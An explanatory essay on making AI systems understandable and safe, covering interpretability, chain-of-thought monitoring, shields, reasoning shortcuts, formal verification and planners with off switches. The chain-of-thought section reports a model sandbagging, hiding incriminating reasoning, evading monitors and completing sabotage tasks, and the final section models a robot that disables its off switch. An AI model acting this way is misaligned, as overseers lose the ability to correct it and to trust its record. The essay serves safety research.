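*Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) uses an analogy to argue for designing AI systems to be understandable. Someone who wants safe transport has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. They could repair the car or study the elephant until they can make it behave predictably. Studying the elephant stands for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs by examining its internals. Repairing the car stands for Russell's approach, which Krueger describes as neurosymbolic and based on modularity, probabilistic programming and formal methods.

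The argument behind the analogy is that if people can build systems they understand without giving up much performance, then intelligent behaviour must rest on simple principles that people can recognise, some of which older AI research has already suggested. Krueger asks why it should be easier to extract these principles from a network than to build them in deliberately. He admits that the condition may be false, since a concept such as fairness might not reduce to simple principles. He also says that he wrote the post in about an hour and isn't claiming that Russell's approach is clearly superior.

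Wentworth replied that we have something more like the car in *The Flintstones* than a broken car. The Flintstones' car looks like a car only while the driver's legs are out of sight. He said nobody knows the principles for building a real one, so people study the elephant to learn them. Krueger answered that this would make mechanistic interpretability much harder, because researchers would also have to use its tools to learn the principles. He also thought Wentworth's earlier argument was irrelevant, because it is about how concepts connect to the world, whereas much interpretability work is about how a system uses its concepts in a larger procedure. Neurosymbolic methods can enforce properties of that procedure, such as its division into modules.

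Here the two nearly agreed. Wentworth wrote that he was "totally on board" with using neural networks to ground symbols and building readable logic on top of them. But he insisted that engineers can't just train a network to output certain symbols and assume the symbols mean what was intended. Somebody has to find the right structures inside the network and attach the symbols to those, which requires interpretability. Dividing the system into modules doesn't help much if nobody knows what the information passed between them means.

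Krueger could find no substantive disagreement in this reply, except over the meaning of "interpretability". Wentworth's claim is true by definition if the word means having well-grounded symbols, but Krueger thinks it is false if the word means today's mechanistic interpretability, because people could become justifiably confident in other ways. They might learn which training methods produce the intended meanings, test the system extensively, or combine both with some study of its internals.

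Krueger and Wentworth both accept the design of the hybrid car but disagree about how to establish that its "pedestrian" symbol refers to pedestrians. On Krueger's view, thorough road testing and a good theory of training could be enough. On Wentworth's, someone must look inside the network. Tests cover only the streets that somebody thought to include, and an account of the network's internals can be mistaken or incomplete. On either view, the car's symbolic half does not help establish what the symbol refers to.

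Other researchers in the discussion questioned how much anyone needs to understand about a model. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, argued that people could get some signal of whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word. Krueger suspected that they would probably need to know even that. Koen Holtman compared a deep network to a program that an amateur wrote and adjusted until it passed every test. He wrote that software engineers who need provable safety gave up long ago on proving such code safe after the fact, and instead write new code that they can prove things about.

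### The argument from size

Some defenders of deep learning argue that a system is hard to understand because of what it has to know, whatever form it stores that knowledge in. A model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, must represent an enormous range of things, including some that never existed. On this view, a model made of rules instead of weights would also be hard to read if it predicted equally well.

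A system can be fully explicit and still explain almost nothing. In a common type of neural network, each unit outputs zero if its weighted total is negative and passes the total on if it isn't. Once we know which units have positive totals, the network reduces to one linear formula. Engineers can therefore rewrite the network as a decision tree that checks whether each unit's total is positive, then applies the formula for that pattern of results. The tree behaves exactly like the network, but for a network with 100 such units it could have up to 2^100 branches, or about 10^30. Anyone can follow a single decision through its 100 checks, yet each check may involve a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values.

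An efficient symbolic system would be much smaller than this tree, so the dispute is about how much smaller. People who make the argument from size compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to one written in 5 million lines of Python, with a million meaningless variable names, and say the Python version is only slightly less inscrutable. If working out the meaning of one variable takes an hour, a million variables would take about 500 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year. That is a quarter of the work that went into Cyc, so it is a lot of work but possible. At the same rate, the 100 million weights would take 50,000 person-years, so a difference of degree can matter a great deal for systems of moderate size. The argument from size is right for a system with a trillion unlabelled parts, which would take 500 million person-years.

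Its opponents point to large symbolic models that people already use with confidence. The Unity game engine simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics. No one person understands the whole of any of these systems, but specialists can maintain their own parts. These examples show that size alone doesn't make a system unreadable. They are less useful as models for a general AI, because people wrote them deliberately, mostly for subjects with compact laws. Nobody has comparable laws for everyday knowledge, such as the colour of tyres or the etiquette of wearing white.

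Readers can also learn something from a system without reading all of it. In a large rule base, an investigator can trace the one decision that went wrong, or search for every rule that mentions pedestrians. Neither task grows in proportion to the number of rules. Predicting what the system will do in a new situation is harder, because any of the rules might be relevant. As a system grows, explicit rules therefore seem likely to keep more of their value for investigating an accident than for guaranteeing beforehand that none will happen.

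### Readable systems have to compete

Krueger's condition includes competitiveness because a system that people understand but that does its job badly will lose out to one that works, and so won't make anyone safer. Past experience is discouraging, since learned networks displaced many hand-built systems for vision, speech and translation.

Designers can constrain training to make a system more readable, but light constraints leave it about as messy as before, and heavy ones remove the flexibility that makes deep learning work. However, a constraint that matches the real structure of the problem can improve performance. A program built on the assumption that objects persist when they are out of view doesn't have to learn this from examples. Designers would then get readability without losing performance, but only where people already understand the problem.

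Supporters of probabilistic programming are more hopeful. A talk abstract published in June by Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026) reports programs that have about a twentieth as many lines as expert hand-written code and run at least as fast. It also reports special hardware that uses 100 to 10,000 times less power for such programs, and says that this kind of AI may scale far more efficiently than large neural models. But the measured comparison is with hand-written code, not with a large network doing the same job. *Research Agenda* proposes building a powerful world-model that people could easily interpret, but this too has yet to be shown possible.

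### Networks that are easier to read

The interpretability of pure deep learning has changed since 2022. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they removed pieces of the network to find the smallest part that could still do the task, called a circuit. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit sharply reduced performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

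*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. A weight in an ordinary, dense network can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. In the sparse networks, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense networks.

These models show that designers can make a network more readable without adding symbols, which weakens the assumption that people must choose between symbols and opacity. But the models are small and specially trained, and the tasks are simple. By one estimate, useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, though someone who worked on the method considers this pessimistic because the team hadn't tried hard to make it fast. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with an existing dense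 one, adding "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. This might eventually help people read networks that weren't designed to be readable.

Progress in understanding the largest networks is real but incomplete. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* notes that these networks have too many connections for anyone to trace fully, and that some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated topics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that several breakthroughs have convinced him that interpretability research is on the right track, but that AI itself is further ahead and moving very quickly. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is more pessimistic. Its author no longer believes that this research is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

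### The readable record in the chain of thought

People can read a language model's chain of thought without any special tools, and companies use it to look for signs of misconduct. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report this statement and list five conditions that such monitoring depends on:

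- The text exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
- The text is in readable human language.
- The text matches the computation that the model performs.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour that shows up in the text.
- Reading the text adds something to watching the model's actions.

Wentworth's problem also applies to the condition that what a model writes must match its computation. A model might write that it is fixing a bug while it computes how to make a test pass without fixing anything. The words are readable but don't describe what is happening, much like a node labelled "rain" that tracks something else.

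In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this record had become less useful in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Davies and Bearman, citing OpenAI's fuller safety report, add that the range of tasks Astra can do without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

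Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But if the monitors that raised those flags read the chain of thought, part of the improvement could come from the same loss of information.

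Astra may not be an isolated case. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times, which lets it do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed that Astra uses this design. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further.

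Outsiders can't easily follow the trend for themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text.

These developments show an advantage of explicit reasoning that Wentworth's argument doesn't undermine. In the hybrid car, only the rule controls the brakes, so the rule can't become a mere record of a decision made elsewhere. A system loses this advantage if it can act without using its symbolic part, as a language model can when calling a tool is optional.

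### What only measurement can decide

A label doesn't prove what a component tracks, because anyone can change the label without changing the system's behaviour. But that argument doesn't establish that hybrids and networks are equally hard to understand, as Wentworth's title claims. Establishing that would require measuring, for systems that do the same job equally well, how many components still lack a known meaning, how long it takes to find each meaning, and how often people get it wrong. The participants in these debates mostly guessed. One imagined a gap of 1,000 units between current understanding and safe use, and thought that turning a large network into a fully labelled web of probabilities would close one to five of those units.

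An experiment could also separate the help that labels give from the false confidence that worries Wentworth. Researchers could give three groups of people the same symbolic model, with correct labels, with only letters, or with one wrong label, and ask them to predict what it does with new inputs. The group with correct labels should do better than the group with letters if labels help, and the group with a wrong label should do worse than the group with letters, and be more confident, if labels also mislead. The sizes of the two effects, together with how often labels are wrong in real systems, would indicate whether labels help on balance.

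## What can be proved about hybrid systems, and under which assumptions

A proof about a self-driving car can cover every crossing that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has tried, whereas driving the car over 10,000 crossings shows only how it behaves at those. A proof would therefore be very strong evidence that a hybrid system is safe, but it can also make people overconfident, because the assumptions are easy to forget once the proof is finished. The clearest example is the shield, the symbolic layer that checks an agent's actions before they take effect.

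### How a shield works

An agent that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts a method for guarding ordinary control systems for use with such agents. In the paper's running example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. It has to learn how, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

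Engineers start by writing a specification in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. For example, a specification might require that a 100-litre tank never overflow or run dry, and that its valve, after opening or closing, stay in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Next, the engineers describe how the tank can behave. They need to know only that up to one litre flows out each second, and that between one and two litres flow in each second while the valve is open. Alshiekh and colleagues call this coarse model an abstraction. It may allow behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must include everything the tank can do.

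A program then works out the safe actions by treating control as a game. At each step, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks "open" or "close". The agent loses if the specification ever fails. The program discards every state from which the environment can force a loss, starting with losses in one move and working backwards until it finds no more. An action is safe if it always leads to one of the remaining states. The game for the tank has only 602 states.

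One result is that the agent must not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could let in six litres. From 93 litres the level would reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. An alarm at 99 litres would come too late, because closing the valve at once might break the three-second rule.

While the system is running, the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or lets it choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. If the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far could turn that action into a violation.

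The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the agent can be a network that nobody understands. How hard the shield is to compute depends on the specification and the abstraction, not on the size of the network.

However, the agent is safe only with the shield. In one version of the method, when the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent receives the reward for the replacement. Training then doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, and the agent would carry them out without the shield.

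### What the guarantee assumes

The system never breaks its specification, provided that all of these conditions hold:

- The abstraction allows everything that the real environment can do.
- The shield's information about the current state is correct.
- The system starts in a state from which it can still avoid a violation.
- Every action goes through the shield, and the equipment carries it out as ordered.

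Alshiekh and colleagues list the need for an abstraction as an assumption, and the other conditions follow from how the proof works. For people to be safe, the specification must also rule out everything harmful, and the theorem cannot establish that it does. For example, Chiatti and colleagues mention shield layers that force a language model's output to follow a given grammar. Such a layer can guarantee that the model writes valid Python, but a valid program can still delete somebody's files.

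The shield stops protecting the tank if something happens that the abstraction rules out. Suppose a pipe bursts and five litres flow into the tank each second. The abstraction doesn't allow this, so it counts as a win for the agent, and the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", in which every later action is acceptable. This makes mathematical sense, since the shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, but it removes the protection just when something has gone badly wrong. Engineers would need to treat such an event as an alarm and add a fallback, such as shutting off the water.

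The condition that the shield receives correct information is harder to meet for a car, whose shield relies on a trained network to report pedestrians. Suppose the rule is perfect but the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. In 10,000 encounters, we should expect about 10 misses, and the rule does nothing in any of them because its input is "no pedestrian". If the misses are independent, the chance of no misses is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

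Not every miss causes a collision, since the next camera image may correct it. But no improvement to the rule can reduce the number of misses. To bring the expected number of misses down to 0.01 in 10,000 encounters, the miss rate would have to be one in a million. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three million encounters without a miss.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that some formal guarantees rely on the control layer and don't bound the errors of the vision system that feeds it.

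*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) includes those errors in its guarantee. The method estimates perception error rates from labelled data and computes a range for each. For instance, if a network missed 10 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate would be about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The shield then accounts for every situation that could have produced the observations so far, given these ranges. A reading of "clear road" therefore no longer rules out a pedestrian, and the shield may block the car from speeding up.

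This guarantee is weaker than the one for the tank. It holds only if engineers know how the system responds to actions and the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. Even then, it gives only a lower bound on the probability of staying safe over a limited number of steps. The ranges also apply only to conditions like those in the labelled data. If every labelled picture shows a street in daylight, the guarantee does not cover driving at night.

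Marra and colleagues likewise write that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment, and that reasoning over longer periods can greatly increase the computation required. When full certification isn't feasible, they suggest bounding the probability of failure, certifying individual components, or giving guarantees only for stated operating conditions.

Even a small plan can contain many assumptions. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* gives the example of a robot that fastens screws. Before the robot tightens a screw, its planner checks that the screw fits the hole and that the torque will stay below 0.6 newton metres. The hole's size comes from a design file, and the screw's size comes from a vision model whose estimate has a confidence of 0.70. If the vision model is wrong, the plan can pass every check and still damage the part.

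The torque limit can also be wrong. In the example, the robot repeatedly damages screw threads, and the system lowers the limit to 0.55, subject to an expert's approval. A plan that used 0.58 would have passed the check before the change and failed it afterward. The proposal accurately describes its plans as checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions", but a plan can pass that check and still damage the threads if the limit is too high.

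### How a network can satisfy a rule with the wrong symbols

A network can satisfy the rules and get every answer right in training even though the meanings it has learned for its symbols are different from the intended ones. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It differs from an ordinary detection error, since a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 has still learned roughly what a pedestrian is.

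*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a set of learned concepts that achieves the best possible score on the training data without matching the true concepts. Longer training can't remove a shortcut because the score can't improve.

They illustrate the problem with a car much like the hybrid car described earlier. Suppose engineers label each training picture only "stop" or "go" and don't mark the lights or the pedestrians. Proponents often say neurosymbolic systems can learn from such limited labels because the rule supplies the rest. The network reads the whole picture and outputs the two symbols "red light" and "pedestrian" jointly. The rule is still *stop if red light or pedestrian*.

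| What is in the street | Correct decision | Outputs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | "Red light", "pedestrian" or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | "Red light", "pedestrian" or both |
| Both | Stop | "Red light", "pedestrian" or both |

The case with neither has only one possible output. Each of the other cases has three, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments of meaning fit every training label. One is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

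Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for this count. Let *g* be a true situation, α a function that turns each situation into symbols, and β the rule that turns symbols into a decision. The formula counts the functions α for which β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every situation *g* in the training data. In the car example, each of the 4 situations has 4 possible outputs, so there are 4^4 = 256 functions, of which 27 meet this condition.

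In one shortcut, the network reports every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops correctly in all its training pictures, but its explanation for stopping is wrong. Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing the network in an ambulance. The edit described earlier deletes "red light" from the rule, so the ambulance drives at the pedestrian.

With 15 of the 27 possible assignments, this edit would let the ambulance drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian. For the ambulance to stop whenever there is a pedestrian, the output must include "pedestrian" in both situations that contain one. That leaves two acceptable outputs for each of these situations and all three for a red light alone, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 acceptable assignments. The edit needs no retraining, but it is safe only if the symbols have the right meanings.

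The count is not a probability. Training doesn't pick one of the 27 assignments at random, and the intended one may be easier to learn because red lights and people look different. The formula also assumes that each picture determines the true situation, that the situation determines the label, and that the network could learn any assignment. Within those limits, it shows that the labels and the rule alone can't tell the engineers which assignment they have. (Experiments have found shortcuts in trained systems, so the problem is not only theoretical.)

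Under some rules, far more wrong assignments fit the labels. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, the label depends only on whether an odd number of three symbols are true. Four of the eight possible combinations produce each label, so a model can map each true combination to any of four and still predict the label correctly. By the formula, 4^8 = 65,536 assignments fit the labels, even when the training data contain every combination.

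More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem in general. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) states that even with infinite data, the best possible training result doesn't ensure that the network learns the intended concepts. Changing the reasoning method doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), all neurosymbolic architectures have the same deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always gives the same output for the same situation. The task itself causes the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that labels alone can identify the true concepts only if each label follows from a single combination of concepts.

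Marra and colleagues give an extreme example. A network receives three pictures of handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### What removes shortcuts, and what it costs

Engineers can rule out shortcuts by giving the network more information or less freedom. Marconato and colleagues analyse several ways to do this. Applying their formulas to the car gives these counts:

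| Addition to the stop and go labels | Assignments left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | None |
| Correct symbols for pictures with only a pedestrian | 9 | Some labelling by hand |
| A second network must rebuild the picture from the symbols | 6 | Extra training, hard for complex pictures |
| Ambulance decisions as a second task | 4 | More driving decisions to collect and label |
| Correct symbols for all three kinds of "stop" picture | 1 | Much more labelling by hand |
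| Separate processing of lights and pedestrians | 1 | Knowing which part of the picture matters for each symbol |

The most straightforward remedy is to label the symbols directly. This works in the car example because there are only two symbols, but Marconato and colleagues consider full labelling impractical in many applications. It also brings back some of the labelling work that the hybrid was attractive for avoiding. If only a few situations are labelled, the system can still learn the wrong symbols in the others.

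Rebuilding the picture forces the network to give different outputs for different situations, because the second network couldn't otherwise tell them apart. But the symbols can still be swapped. In one of the six remaining assignments, "red light" means a pedestrian and "pedestrian" means a red light, so the ambulance would stop for red lights but not for pedestrians.

Training on the ambulance's decisions as well removes this possibility. The four remaining assignments differ only in whether the network reports a red light when there is also a pedestrian. This difference doesn't affect what the car or the ambulance does, but it would affect a third system that records which drivers ran a red light. Adding tasks therefore helps most when engineers know beforehand how people will use the symbols.

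Separate processing means that the "red light" output can depend only on the lights and the "pedestrian" output only on the people. This is easy when the inputs arrive separately, as when the same network reads one handwritten digit after another. In a street scene, the system first has to find the part of the picture that shows the traffic light, which may require additional labels.

Separate processing also needs the right training data. Suppose the pictures never show a pedestrian crossing on a green light. The "pedestrian" output could then always be false without causing an error, because the red light would account for every stop. The car would be unprepared for the earlier example, in which the light is green and a woman steps off the kerb. Marconato and colleagues also find that separate processing is not enough when the training data leave out some combinations, and conclude that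 there is no general recipe for avoiding shortcuts.

More recent work tries to reduce the labelling. Prototypical methods give the network at least one labelled example of a concept and classify new inputs by their similarity to such examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) derives how many shortcuts remain when only some concepts have labelled examples. The result assumes the network's internal representation keeps the concepts apart. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that such methods provably reduce shortcuts under mild conditions of this kind, but that engineers must still design a training penalty by hand for each task.

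Engineers can also check the rules before they train anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a program that searches for alternative meanings that satisfy all the rules. In one example, a network must learn the digits 0 to 3 knowing only that the pictures of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the pictures of 1 and 2 do too. If each picture must get a different digit, 8 of the 24 possible assignments fit. Labelling the picture of 0 narrows these to two, and also labelling the picture of 1 leaves only the correct one.

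Checking only whether any two meanings could be swapped can miss other ways of reassigning them. Takemura and colleagues give the example of three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, where each must be one more than the last and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two breaks the rule, but replacing 0, 1, 2 with 1, 2, 0 satisfies it.

The search can require a great deal of computation as the number of symbols grows. The program needs only one alternative assignment to show that a shortcut exists, but it may have to rule out every alternative to show that none does. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Finding the smallest set of additional rules that removes every shortcut is also hard in general.

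A clean result assumes that the network never reads two different digits as the same one, because the standard check considers only one-to-one assignments. In another of their examples, the network learns the digits 0 to 4 from four sums, and only the intended one-to-one assignment fits. But the sums also allow a network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. It reads 2 + 3 as 3 + 2, which is still 5, and 2 + 4 as 3 + 3, which is still 6. The program can also search for assignments that aren't one-to-one, and engineers should use that option unless they have another reason to believe that the network gives each digit a different reading.

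### The cost of exact reasoning

Even when the symbols have the right meanings, the reasoning can take too long. Many hybrids work with probabilities, as the more careful version of the hybrid car did. To find the probability that a rule holds, we can list every combination of true and false symbols, keep those that satisfy the rule, and add up their probabilities. Researchers call this weighted model counting. With a probability of 0.03 for a red light and 0.94 for a pedestrian, three combinations require the car to stop:

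- red light only: 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018
- pedestrian only: 0.97 × 0.94 = 0.9118
- both: 0.03 × 0.94 = 0.0282

The total is about 0.94, as before. Two symbols have four combinations, and each additional symbol doubles the number. A driving dataset that Marconato and colleagues use has 21 symbols, which gives about two million combinations, and 100 symbols would give about 10^30.

Some methods avoid listing every combination in many cases. However, *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) explains that weighted model counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Even approximating the count with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is very unlikely to exist.

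Random sampling works poorly for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety, because the number of samples needed grows as the probability shrinks. Estimating a one-in-a-million chance of a violation to within 10%, with 95% confidence, would take hundreds of millions of samples. Maene and colleagues show that estimating the training signal can become easier as a network grows more confident in its symbols, but training on large problems may never reach that point.

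A common solution is to compile the rule once into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which the system can then evaluate quickly for each new input. However, the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the rule.

Marra and colleagues accept these limits but object to the conclusion that neurosymbolic methods can't scale. The hardness results concern the worst case, and many practical rules have a structure that makes them easier. Some algorithms also give guaranteed lower and upper bounds that tighten as the program runs. If the permitted risk is 1% and the bounds have reached 0.1% and 0.4%, the program can stop, because the exact risk no longer affects the decision. Such bounds seem more useful for safety than a fast estimate with an unknown error.

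### Verifying the network and the rule together

A proof about the stop rule assumes that the rule's inputs are right, so an obvious next step is to verify the network together with the rule. Engineers can already verify some properties of a network by itself, usually robustness, which means that small changes to the input, such as slightly different pixel values, don't change the answer. Even without the rule, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, and Chiatti and colleagues note that the available guarantees often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

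Adding a probabilistic reasoner makes exact verification harder. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study a car in which one network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car ahead, and they ask whether a small change to the image could make the system break this rule.

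Suppose that, over all such changes, the probability of a red light stays between 0.3 and 0.4, of a car ahead between 0.7 and 0.8, and of braking between 0.6 and 0.9. The system satisfies the rule if it brakes, or if it accelerates when there is no red light and no car ahead. The worst case combines the lowest probability of braking with the highest probabilities of a red light and a car. The rule then holds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.65. Manginas and colleagues count the system as robust when this minimum is above 0.5, so it is robust in this case.

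The worst case always lies at a combination of lowest and highest values. With *n* symbols there can be 2^*n* such combinations, and each may need its own weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues show that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, roughly a hard search in which every step includes a hard count. Compiling the rule beforehand removes the repeated counting but leaves an NP-hard problem for each input.

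The practical method from Manginas and colleagues approximates the answer. It joins the networks and the compiled rule into one large calculation and passes ranges of values through it. In the example, the method could ignore that braking and accelerating are alternatives and combine the lowest probability of each. It would then give a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.61, which is too low. The method's lower bounds are never too high, so a system that passes is certain to have the property, though a system that has it may not pass. Manginas and colleagues report that the method scales far better than exact methods, and they applied it to two six-layer networks on real driving images.

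Although hybrids are harder to verify exactly, engineers can specify more meaningful properties for them, such as that a car must brake at a red light. For an end-to-end network, they can often say only that the output shouldn't change much when the input changes slightly.

However, the verified property is easy to misread, because it concerns whether the system's action agrees with its own symbols. Suppose there is a red light and both networks fail to detect it. They give probabilities of 0.01 for a red light, 0.01 for a car ahead and 0.01 for braking. The rule then holds with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, so the system passes easily while the car accelerates through the light. If small changes to the picture don't affect these probabilities much, the system can even be proved robust while making this mistake.

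Marra and colleagues say researchers don't yet know, in general, when guarantees about individual components extend to the whole system. They also warn that a model may provably satisfy its specification and still fail to do what the user intended, if its symbols don't have the specified meanings.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only dependable way to control machines more intelligent than people, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. Their plan relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. An untrusted AI could write both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. A small, trusted checker would then reject any program whose proof failed, much as Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs.

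*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The water-tank shield has a small version of each part. Its abstraction is the world model, its temporal-logic rules are the safety specification, and its solved game does the verifier's job. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as director.

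In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that this can work for the most serious dangers. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that nobody has such rules for biology or most of the physical world. Even with perfect rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world, and those data are often impossible to collect. A proof would then hold only for a rough approximation of what the AI will do.

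Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They make their guarantees explicitly relative to the world model, allow bounds on probability instead of certainty, and describe world models and proofs of very different strengths. A world model also doesn't have to be exact. The shield for the tank needs only limits on how fast water can flow in and out, and it works however the water moves within those limits. A cautious model like this avoids much of the need for detailed physics, but it also blocks some harmless actions.

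This reply is convincing where engineers can set reliable limits on what the environment will do. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to people. Guaranteeing that a chatbot's answers never contribute to serious harm would require limits on what every reader might do with them. If the model of readers' behaviour covered every possibility, the system would probably have to block nearly every answer. A narrower model would rest on guesses about what people do. Better automatic provers wouldn't remove this difficulty, because they can find proofs faster but can't supply missing facts about the world.

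Some useful guarantees need only a small world model. For example, engineers could try to prove that a coding agent's permission system never lets it write outside one folder, whatever the language model outputs, including commands meant to escape the folder. The proof wouldn't require anyone to define "pedestrian" or predict how people behave. It would have to assume that the operating system and hardware work as described, and it wouldn't show that the code inside the folder is harmless.

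## Whether explicit goals and planning make a system more dangerous

Many hybrid designs include an explicit planner. The best-known accounts of how AI could become dangerous describe a system that plans towards a stated objective, so some critics argue that adding planners to neural networks could make them less safe.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays in operation, keeps its goal unchanged and has plenty of resources. A sufficiently advanced system will therefore tend to seek these things unless its designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't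 do if it is switched off.

The argument is about planners that can act on the people and equipment that control them, so it doesn't apply to every hybrid. The car with the stop rule has explicit knowledge but no planner, and Cyc answers questions without pursuing a goal. AlphaGo has a planner, but it can only choose moves on a Go board, and none of those moves affects its off switch.

### A planner and its off switch

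Suppose a robot's only objective is to make as many deliveries as possible. It will make 100 if it is left on, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts. It can disable the switch, but that would take as long as making two deliveries.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected number of deliveries is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it disables the switch, the expected number is 98. The planner compares the two numbers and disables the switch. Nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving. It would make the same choice whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 2%.

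The same example supports explicit planning. The step "disable switch" appears in the plan before the robot does anything, so a person can read it and object, or a shield can reject every plan that contains it. An end-to-end network that sent commands straight to the motors would produce no such step to read.

But a rule can forbid only what the planner's vocabulary can express. Suppose the robot can also take a route through a basement, where the switch's radio signal doesn't reach. This plan loses one delivery, leaving 99, and has no step involving the switch. If the planner's model includes the radio signal, engineers can rule out both tricks by forbidding any plan that leaves the robot unable to receive a stop command. But if the robot has only learned from past trips that basement routes rarely end early, that rule can't exclude the basement plan, because nothing in the plan represents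 the lost signal.

Engineers can also edit the objective. The table shows the expected score for each option under several versions.

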